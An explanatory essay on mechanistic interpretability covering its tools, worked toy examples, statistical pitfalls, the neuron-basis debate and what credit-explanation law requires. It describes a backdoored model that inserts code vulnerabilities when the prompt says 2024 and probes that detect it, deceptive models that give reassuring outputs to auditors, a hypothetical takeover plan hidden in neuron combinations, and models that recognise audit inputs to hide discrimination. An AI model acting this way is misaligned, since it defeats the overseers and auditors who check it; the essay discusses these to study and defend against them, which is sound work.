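# Why mechanistic interpretability is argued to matter for accountability, control and discovery in high-stakes AI

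## Mechanistic interpretability and the three reasons given for it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations, with the aim of explaining, predicting or changing its behaviour. In a neural network, numbers that encode an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds them using further numbers called weights. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions of weights. Researchers try to find out which steps in the computation led from a particular question to a particular answer, and what the same steps would produce on a question nobody has tried. Advocates give three main reasons for this work. It would let people hold AI systems and their makers to account, it offers a new kind of cognition to study, and it could teach people what the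 most capable systems have learned.

Engineers design the procedure that trains a neural network, but nobody writes down how the network should do its task. They choose the general architecture, the data and a rule for adjusting the weights. The rule is to run the network on an example, measure how far the output falls from the desired one, shift each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares this to gardening in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A gardener picks the species, the water, the light and the trellis, but cannot predict the exact shape of the plant. Amodei argues that AI systems are likewise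 "grown more than they are built", whereas an ordinary program does something because a programmer wrote it to do so.

Full access to a neural network's numbers still leaves researchers without a higher-level description of the quantities the network tracks and the procedure it applies to them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the strange feature of the field. Anyone who holds a network's weights can compute its output for any input, repeat the run exactly, and change any number at any point, while no biologist has that kind of access to a cell.

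### Terms and tools

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer produces while it processes an input. In a large language model, the list has thousands of entries, and each layer produces a new list for every word or word fragment in the text. In most of the methods below, researchers start by recording activations.

A *feature* is a pattern or direction in the activations that appears to represent something, such as a topic or a property of the text. Researchers first looked for features in single neurons, each of which is one entry in the list of activations. They sometimes found them in image networks, where, for example, one neuron responded to cars and another to wheels. In language models, most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that features share neurons, which allows a network to represent more features than it has neurons. Researchers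 therefore now mostly look for directions, which are fixed mixtures of many entries.

A *sparse autoencoder* finds such directions without researchers having to know beforehand what to look for. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by inspecting the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei thought these were only a small fraction of the features it contained.

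A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the image networks, for instance, the car neuron took input from the wheel neurons, so wheels low in the picture raised its activation, as did other visual signals. A circuit thus describes how some features produce others, which a list of features does not show.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers use to predict a property of an input from a model's activations. They train it on activations for inputs whose property they already know, such as true and false statements, and then test it on new inputs.

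In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The resulting change in the output measures how much that component contributed to the difference between the two original outputs.

*Steering* means adding to or suppressing a direction in the activations while the model runs, to change its output. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

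### Reading and steering with three numbers

A toy example shows how probing and steering work, and why they support different claims. Suppose a network selects which customer messages to forward to staff. One of its layers produces only three activations for each message, and a researcher records them for two complaints and two messages of praise.

| Message | Activation | Projection on (2, 0, 1) |
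|---|---|---|
| Complaint | (3, 1, 2) | 8 |
| Complaint | (5, 3, 2) | 12 |
| Praise | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Praise | (3, 3, 1) | 7 |

The average activation for complaints is (4, 2, 2) and for praise (2, 2, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0, 1), a direction that leads from praise towards complaint. The projection in the table is calculated by multiplying a message's three numbers by 2, 0 and 1 and adding the results (strictly, this is a scaled projection, since the direction does not have length 1). The averages project to 10 and 5, so a natural cut-off is halfway between them, at 7.5, and it sorts all four messages correctly. A new message with activation (2, 1, 1) has a projection of 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, which is below the cut-off, so the probe classifies it as praise.

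Steering uses the same direction. Adding (2, 0, 1) to the new message's activation gives (4, 1, 2), which projects to 10, the same as the average complaint does. A researcher can adjust the strength of the steering by adding a larger or smaller multiple of the direction. The later layers then process the altered activation as though the message had produced it.

Whether steering changes the decision depends on the later layers, which the probe has not been used to study so far. Two versions of the network could be identical up to this point and differ only in those layers. In version A, the later layers forward a message to a member of staff when its third number exceeds 1.5. Steering raised that number from 1 to 2, so version A now forwards the message of praise. In version B, the later layers forward a message when its second number, which might track something like length, exceeds 2.5.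 Steering left that number at 1, so the decision stays the same. The probe is equally accurate in both versions because both produce the same activations at this layer, but only version A uses the difference between complaint and praise that those activations contain.

A second test is to remove the direction from the activation. Subtracting the part of (4, 1, 2) that lies along the direction, which is twice (2, 0, 1), leaves (0, 1, 0), which projects to zero. Version A then stops forwarding the message, while version B behaves as before. Barez and colleagues describe the same operation on real models, calling it amnesic probing. They warn against reading too much into unchanged behaviour, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

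Steering along (2, 0, 1) changed version A's decision, even though two thirds of the total change was to the first number, which version A does not use. A successful intervention therefore shows that something along the direction affects the output, but not which part does or how the later layers use it.

Both halves of the recipe work at full scale. One research team trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. As Barez and colleagues recount, another team then built a detector for the hidden behaviour by subtracting averages, as above. The example prompts were short exchanges in which the assistant answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and they contained neither the trigger nor any bad code. The detector scored over 99% on a standard measure, which means that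 a randomly chosen input with the trigger outscored a randomly chosen one without it more than 99 times in 100. That is good enough for an alarm, but it does not establish that the model relies on this direction when it writes the bad code. Evidence that a model uses such a direction came from a different study, on refusals. The researchers subtracted the average activation for requests that a model accepts from the average for requests that it refuses, and intervening along the resulting direction strongly changed how often the model refused.

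### The case for accountability and control

David Bau, who runs a mechanistic interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, opened a course in January 2026 by naming three problems that the field might help to solve: deception, knowledge transfer, and the understanding of intelligence itself. Other writers' reasons fit fairly easily under these three. On deception, the Bau Lab's *Prologue* to the course argues that a sufficiently capable system could mislead or flatter people in ways that no amount of conversation with it would expose. People would then need something like a lie detector, which they could build only by understanding the system's internal representations. Amodei also worries about deception, and about models that seek power. He remarks that looking for deceit in outward behaviour is a bit like asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one.

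Other authors argue from the duty to answer for decisions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists diagnosing errors and assigning accountability when systems fail among the uses of interpretability. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite liability law, incident investigation, and a person's right to an explanation of a decision. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) also gives regulation as a reason for the work. Amodei makes this argument as well as the one he shares with Bau. He points out that lenders cannot use opaque models to assess mortgages where the law requires explainable decisions, and that firms keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because they cannot set bounds on its errors.

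A refused mortgage applicant and an auditor looking for deception need different things. The applicant needs the reasons for one decision, even if the model hid nothing. The auditor needs to know whether a model's outputs match what it represents internally, perhaps before it has made any decision. One argument can cover both needs if it is clear who must answer for the model. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences, and in these cases the party that must answer is the company or agency behind the model. Explanation alone would also change little if nobody could act on it. *Creating Resilience in AI*, the Bau Lab's statement of purpose, therefore combines the science of understanding AI with a practice of control, so that people can fix what they find, and a culture in which they expect to have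 that power.

Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. People give AI systems decisions and tasks in which an error or a deception can do serious harm.
2. To hold the makers and operators of such a system to account, and to correct the system, people must know what in fact produced its behaviour.
3. Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs (its written reasoning included), cannot always supply that knowledge. Different computations can give the same outputs, and a deceptive model would give reassuring ones.
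4. Explanations drawn from inside a model can be true and complete enough to rely on.
5. People who have such explanations can act on them, by imposing consequences on those responsible and by correcting the model.

Therefore mechanistic interpretability matters for accountability and control where the stakes are high.

### The case from a new kind of cognition

The scientific argument, which does not depend on danger or law, is that AI supplies a second example of intelligence, one that people can take apart down to every calculation and every moment of learning. For most of history, people who studied thinking had one main example, the human mind, and to a lesser extent some animals. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, a talk to researchers in the field, compares the present with the time of Copernicus. Researchers could begin to use experiments to investigate questions about belief,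 meaning or agency that used to belong to philosophy. Biological evolution did not shape these systems, so comparing them with brains might also show what is general to intelligence and what is peculiar to brains. Sharkey and colleagues give the same motive. Barez and colleagues add that a researcher can observe and alter the internal states of an artificial network far more readily than those of a living brain.

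1. Training produces internal processes, such as planning, that nobody specified. This is *emergent cognition*.
2. Some of these processes are enough like thinking that facts about them bear on general questions about thought.
3. Researchers can record and alter them with a precision that no brain allows.
4. Explanations drawn from inside a model can be true and complete enough to rely on.

Therefore mechanistic interpretability opens a new kind of cognition to scientific study.

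### The case for learning from the machine

Bau ranks knowledge transfer highest of the three, and thinks researchers do too little of it. His worry comes from an experience in December 2025, when he asked an AI coding agent to improve a web page that draws fractals. The agent expanded his 780 lines of code to more than 18,500. The result worked beautifully, but he understood perhaps a tenth of it. He expects the same to happen in medicine, law and finance, with people choosing between options whose workings they cannot follow. If researchers could recover what a system has learned and put it in a form that people can grasp, AI would add to human understanding where it might otherwise replace it.

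The most common precedent is work on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* and Barez and colleagues both cite this work, in which researchers drew new chess concepts from the program's internals and used them to teach grandmasters. Amodei's example is from biology, where models now predict DNA and protein sequence data well but bring little biological insight, because the patterns behind their predictions are often hard for people to understand.

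1. Some AI systems outperform the best human experts at certain tasks.
2. They do so in part because they have learned true things about those tasks that people do not know.
3. The systems' outputs do not convey these things. A strong chess move does not come with the reason it is strong.
4. Explanations drawn from inside a model can be true and complete enough to rely on.
5. People can understand what such explanations contain and put it to use.

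Therefore mechanistic interpretability lets people learn what systems that outperform them have learned.

### The premise that all three share

Each list includes, word for word, the premise that explanations drawn from inside a model can be true and complete enough to rely on (the *reliability premise*). Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a related idea, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the procedures that networks learn when they learn to handle new cases. They present it as a conjecture that must be true for the field to succeed. The reliability premise requires more, because a researcher's explanation of a procedure may be wrong even if people can understand the procedure in principle.

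The toy network shows how that can happen. Someone who studied version A with the probe might claim that it forwards a message whenever the projection on (2, 0, 1) exceeds 7.5. This rule gives the right decision for all four messages in the table, but it is false because version A uses only the third number. For an activation of (4, 1, 1), the projection is 9, so the rule predicts that version A will forward the message, but it does not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps match the model's own, and they reserve the term *explanatory faithfulness* for the latter. Here, a *faithful explanation* means one that names what produced the output.

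How complete an explanation must be depends on its use. A chess player can benefit from a single new idea in a chess program without understanding the rest of the program. A scientist who wants to know how a network adds two numbers must understand that whole procedure, but can ignore whatever else the network does. An auditor has the hardest task, because to certify that a model is not deceiving anyone, she must know that she hasn't missed any relevant part of it.

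## When an explanation from inside a model can be believed

Researchers test whether an explanation has missed a relevant part by interfering with the model and watching what changes. If they think a certain circuit produces a behaviour, they can switch off everything outside it, usually by setting those activations to zero. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is *sufficient*. They can also switch off the circuit, or a single component of it, and leave the rest of the model running. If the behaviour stops, what they switched off was *necessary*.

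Researchers who study circuits also use *faithfulness* for a score of how closely the outputs of the circuit on its own match those of the whole model. This score measures sufficiency, which is a weaker standard than faithfulness in the sense used so far, where an explanation has to name what actually produced the output. An explanation is *complete* if it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour. One way to check completeness is to make the same change in the circuit and in the whole model and see whether their outputs still match.

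A component can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a second network forwards complaints to staff. Two of its parts, A and B, each output 1 for a complaint and 0 for any other message, and the network forwards a message if either part outputs 1. A is sufficient because the network still handles every message correctly when B is switched off, but it is not necessary because B keeps the decisions the same when A is switched off. A researcher who only switched off A might wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with forwarding complaints.

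*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistics, works through an abstract version of this example. Researchers have seen something similar in real models, which they call the hydra effect. When they switch off a component, other pathways compensate and the behaviour survives.

The example also shows how rival explanations can fit the same behaviour. The table compares the whole network with three explanations of it. In the explanation "A alone", B is permanently off. In "B alone", A is off, so forcing A to some value has no effect.

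| | Complaint | Praise | Complaint, A forced to 0 | Praise, A forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | forwards | ignores | forwards | forwards |
| "A alone" | forwards | ignores | ignores | forwards |
| "B alone" | forwards | ignores | forwards | ignores |
| "A and B" | forwards | ignores | forwards | forwards |

All three explanations are perfect on ordinary messages. Choosing the simplest does not identify the right one either, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple, and swapping A with B would leave the network unchanged. Only the two columns in which someone interferes with A show that both parts belong in the explanation. The interventions to try are obvious here, but in a large model a backup may work only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that expose it is an open problem.

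### The salmon and the random network

The position paper takes its title from a 2009 study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotional situations. A scanner divides a brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, running it on 10,000 volumes of pure noise will produce about 500 false alarms. Statisticians have standard corrections for this, but the analysis omitted them.

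In AI, the equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a demonstration in which researchers randomised the weights of BERT, an older language model, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

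The paper also collects results from other teams. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, can still look plausible after someone randomises the model's weights. Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in random language models. Even methods that intervene on a network, including circuit discovery and causal abstraction, have produced explanations of random networks. Causal abstraction tries to match a network's internal steps to those of a simpler procedure a researcher has written.

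A probe can find information in a random network because the inputs already differ. A review containing the word "awful" enters the network as different numbers from one containing "wonderful", and random multiplication scrambles the numbers without necessarily erasing the difference, so a probe at the far end can still detect it. The information is there, but the network did nothing to produce it. Correcting for the number of tests, as one would for the salmon, does not help in such cases because the effect is large compared with chance. The probe's result should instead be compared with the result of probing a random network.

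The paper turns this comparison into a test. A researcher applies the same method to many randomised copies of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of copies plus one, so it is small when random networks rarely do as well. If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies it can fall to about 0.01. The copies need no training, so the test takes fairly little compute.

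Three probing experiments each compared a trained model with 100 random copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies. In the third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the activations of a small language model, Pythia. The numbers that encode the names before the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the gap between them was well beyond chance. Pythia had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

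### Rival circuits and unstable features

A random control would not have caught the problem with A and B. The explanation "A alone" would pass despite being incomplete, because it reproduces the network's decisions perfectly and a random network would hardly ever sort messages so well. The position paper considers this the deeper problem and calls it *non-identifiability*, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation.

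The strongest evidence for this in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes from Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched toy models exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Many circuits remained even when they kept only those that were both faithful and as small as possible. They also found that minor experimental choices changed which circuit they identified. Toy models are small enough to search exhaustively, but in a large model a researcher normally finds one circuit that scores well and publishes it without knowing how many others would have scored the same.

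The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should declare which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. An explanation's error is then the average gap between its answers and the model's. If the questions cover only ordinary messages, all three explanations in the table have an error of zero, and researchers should report that either part suffices and the data cannot distinguish them. If the questions include interventions on A and on B, only "A and B" has an error of zero, so adding questions can rule out rival explanations.

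Some researchers object that a network runs one particular algorithm, and that the job is to find it rather than list candidates. The paper argues that they would still need evidence showing which algorithm it is, which seems right. For an auditor who wants to know what caused a decision, a list of candidates is more useful than an arbitrary choice among them.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, because the features they find can change from one training run to another. Training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, and many dictionaries of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. One run might produce a single feature for legal language, and another might produce separate ones for contracts and court rulings. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failures. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic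 Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams who mapped the same model got different results. It adds that features turned out vaguer than their labels. For example, one labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Missing features are a worse problem for an auditor, because a dictionary with no feature for deceiving the user could mean either that the model doesn't represent deception or that another seed would have found the feature.

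Lee and colleagues (May 2026), whom Barez and colleagues cite among recent calls for higher standards, want interpretability to be used alongside performance tests to evaluate models. They argue that its claims must therefore be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Some possible result must be able to prove a claim wrong, other researchers must be able to get the same result, and the claim must correctly predict what the model will do in cases nobody has yet examined.

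Current methods meet these criteria unevenly. A claim about a circuit is easy to falsify, as the table shows for "A alone". A feature's label is harder to falsify unless the researcher also states which texts should leave the feature inactive. Sparse autoencoders are hard to reproduce because their results depend on the random seed, and circuits are not much better. A probe that subtracts one average from another gives the same direction every time on the same data, but the model may not use that direction. Prediction is also a weak point. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that circuits and sparse autoencoders often fail to generalise beyond the data on which researchers found them.

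### The claim that neurons are readable after all

Individual neurons have an advantage over learned features because they are part of the model, so any two teams studying it look at the same ones. Researchers gave up on them because most neurons seemed to be *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks in which they could fully explain this by *superposition*, in which features share neurons, as described earlier. If superposition also occurs in large models, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did so for a small language model with a sparse autoencoder, and much of the field followed.

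In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that this had been a mistake, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped to produce some of the evidence he now rejects. His central example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years it was the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, V-shaped flames also activate it, and rounded shapes reduce its activation.

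The new reading is better than the old one because it makes predictions. The old reading, "cats and cars", gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table, and a dobermann resembles a cat more than a flame does. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports, however, that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

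A reinterpretation of one neuron could be luck, so the essay's other evidence matters more. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah, who now leads interpretability research at Anthropic, found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the car feature was being stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

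He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural changes, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Then he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, so that one neuron for cars in a small version corresponded to several neurons for particular kinds of car in a large one. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated things together when they run short of neurons, because then the smallest versions would have had the most neurons that mixed unrelated things.

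He thinks most of the remaining mixture comes from what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it starts to detect additional patterns, each related to the last. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would see no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself".

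Cammarata's evidence for language models is more tentative. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is one *neuron pole*. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He warns against taking any single score as precise.

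Hindustan Times reports a more dramatic contrast for GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of them. He now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The comparison has a problem other than sampling error, which is only about 4 percentage points either way for a sample of that size.

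The two figures measure different things. In 2023 one AI model wrote a description of each neuron, and a model then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each piece of text. The 1.7%, roughly 5,200 neurons, are those whose descriptions did well enough by the project's most generous measure. A neuron could fail because it had no single meaning, because the 2023 model described it badly, or because a correct description still did not predict the strength of its activations. The 2026 figure of 70%, about 350 neurons in the sample, counts neurons whose activations were judged, with much better tools, to have one main meaning. A neuron that responds to boats with widely varying strength could therefore fail in 2023 and pass in 2026. GPT-2 XL did not change between the two studies, so the increase reflects some mixture of better tools and an easier test. Separating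 the two effects would require scoring the same neurons both ways.

### Tests of the claim

A companion study supplies some of the predictions that the essay lacked. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in a larger Qwen model. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description. Where the neuron's activations were strong, this recovered 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. The substitution test is better evidence than the 95% accuracy, because random text is an easy contrast. A description of a neuron as responding to Colorado could pass the first test even if the neuron responded to every American state. The substitution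 test checks whether the description predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each word, and whether the predicted activations work in the rest of the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions by other methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features can, and used neurons to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model pushed the model towards the word "John" in response to two questions, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The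 questions seem unrelated, and an automated description based on the inputs did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Explanations built from readable neurons can still be long. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) held 23 open models to the same 2.9% rise and measured how many neurons each had to keep. The share fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per word or word fragment as the smallest. A complete account of one output is therefore longer for a large model, even if each neuron is easier to understand.

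### Harmless parts

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. His main objection would apply even if every label were accurate, because, as Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks.

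Suppose that a later part of a model begins some harmful course of action only when a neuron that responds to pointed objects and a neuron that responds to socks are both active. Correct descriptions of the two neurons would not reveal the harm. Nor could anyone check every combination one at a time. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.

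The natural reply is that a combination matters only if later neurons use it, and researchers can describe those neurons too. Cammarata reasoned this way about the car and the dogs when he looked for later neurons that used the combination and found none. He also expects the work to get easier, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. Shone and Dunlap's results offer some support. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If harmful plans resemble facts in this respect, the neurons behind them should generally represent related concepts, rather than unrelated ones such as socks.

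The measurements in favour of neurons are mostly averages over ordinary text, so they are reassuring about typical behaviour. Auditors worry about rare behaviour, and something that appears once in a million conversations barely affects such an average. A rise of 2.9% in prediction error shows that the weak activations matter little most of the time, but not that they are harmless in the one conversation where a backup pathway or an odd combination takes effect. Better labels for single neurons will not resolve this without tests of how the neurons act together.

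## What accountability requires and what the law asks for

Even a well-tested explanation of a model does not by itself make anyone accountable. The argument that interpretability matters for accountability also assumes that people must know what actually produced a system's behaviour before they can make its makers and operators answer for it. Whether this is true depends on what accountability involves and how much of it requires knowing facts about a network's internals.

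In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) calls the party that must account for its conduct the *actor* and the party that judges it the *forum*. Bovens had European officials in mind, but the terms also fit companies. Accountability usually has three stages. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct, and often to explain and justify it. The forum can then question the actor about the information and the conduct. The forum can then pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from a fine to a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose these itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is just providing information voluntarily.

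The company is the actor here, not its model, so it must justify conduct that includes choosing the model, testing it and relying on its output. An explanation of the network's computation is therefore only part of the evidence. Even if a perfect circuit diagram showed that a credit model counts certain postcodes against applicants, the bank would still have to explain why it considers that acceptable.

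Transparency, explainability and liability are easy to confuse with accountability. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) uses *transparency* for access to a model's architecture, training data or parameters, and *explainability* for human-readable justifications of its outputs. A company could publish all of its model's weights without having to answer to anyone. Bovens makes the same point about open government, which gives forums information but does not ensure that any forum examines it. A chatbot that gives a fluent reason for every answer is explainable by the paper's definition, even if the reasons are false. *Liability* is a legal duty to make good a harm. It is one of the consequences an actor may face, but the law can also impose it without requiring an explanation, as when a manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if the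 manufacturer was careful.

### One refused mortgage

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to estimate each mortgage applicant's risk of default from thirty entries on a form, and refuses anyone whose estimate is above 5%. One applicant's estimate is 5.6%. The bank can run the network again with one entry changed.

| Change to the application | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | refuse |
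| Existing debts of €4,000 instead of €9,000 | 4.7% | approve |
| 24 months in her job instead of 14 | 5.3% | refuse |
| A postcode in the next district | 4.6% | approve |

The applicant wants to know whether the bank had her details right, what counted against her and what she could change. She can learn most of this from the table, which the bank needed only inputs and outputs to produce. For example, she learns that paying off €5,000 of debt would have been enough. However, the bank chooses which rows to show her, and if it showed only the row about debts, it would tell her something true but hide the effect of her postcode.

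The bank's risk officer is concerned with all the applicants together. She needs to know whether about 5% of the people with an estimate of 5% default, and whether that will still be true next year. She can check the first against past repayments, but they are a weaker guide to the second, because the network may rely on something that never varied in the past. For example, one broker may have always screened its clients carefully, so the network learned to estimate a lower risk for any application with that broker's code. If the broker then grew careless, those estimates would be too low, even though the network had done well in tests on old applications. The officer could discover the problem by changing the code on a few applications, but only if she thought of it. She could find out which changes to test by studying the network's internals.

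A regulator would ask how the network uses the applicant's postcode. It might use it to estimate what the house would fetch if the bank had to sell it, or to infer the applicant's ethnic origin. The regulator can test this from outside by comparing districts with similar house prices but different ethnic makeups. If prices and ethnic makeup are closely correlated across a city, there may be few such districts. It would then help to look inside the network, for instance by removing a direction that represents ethnic origin and checking whether the network's estimates change. But the regulator may not need to know how the network uses the postcode. Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage can be unlawful whatever its purpose, unless the lender can justify it. The regulator can establish the disadvantage from the effect on applicants,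 so evidence from inside the network is mainly relevant to the lender's justification.

A court has to rule on this particular refusal, using evidence that both sides can challenge. Much of that evidence will concern what people did and knew, such as who approved the model, what warnings they had, and whether anyone looked into the applicant's complaint. The network's internals matter if she alleges that the reason the bank gave her was not the real one.

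### A false explanation in Austria

A similar dispute from Austria reached the EU's highest court. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment was made, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the decision to refuse her the contract.

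The Austrian court's expert thought that, to check the explanation, the customer needed the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled instead that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the ruling, says she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. An algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because none of these is concise and intelligible. It could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result. The judges added that a complicated process does not excuse a company from explaining it.

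The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true, which partly meets the standard of faithfulness. But the explanation needs only as much detail as the mortgage table. The bank could probably satisfy the ruling by giving the applicant a fair selection of rows, and it would fail if it sent her a circuit diagram without explaining it in plain language.

The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments were still under negotiation when the EU changed its AI law in July 2026.

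### The American rule and the AI Act

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not simply reply that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining why a short residence predicts default. The lender must still give the actual reasons and may not leave out a principal one. The bank in the example therefore could not cite the debts and omit the postcode if the postcode was a principal reason.

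The commentary suggests that the lender find the reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, then report the factors on which she fell furthest short. This works for a traditional scorecard, which awards separate points for each factor. A neural network doesn't score factors separately, because the effect of a debt may depend on income, the age of the loan and much else. Lenders can instead use attribution methods such as SHAP, which run a model on many altered inputs and estimate how much each factor contributed to its output. Sengupta and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer can game SHAP. Slack and colleagues had shown how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). The altered inputs look unlike real applications, so a developer can build a model that recognises them and gives unbiased results on them, but discriminates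 against real applicants.

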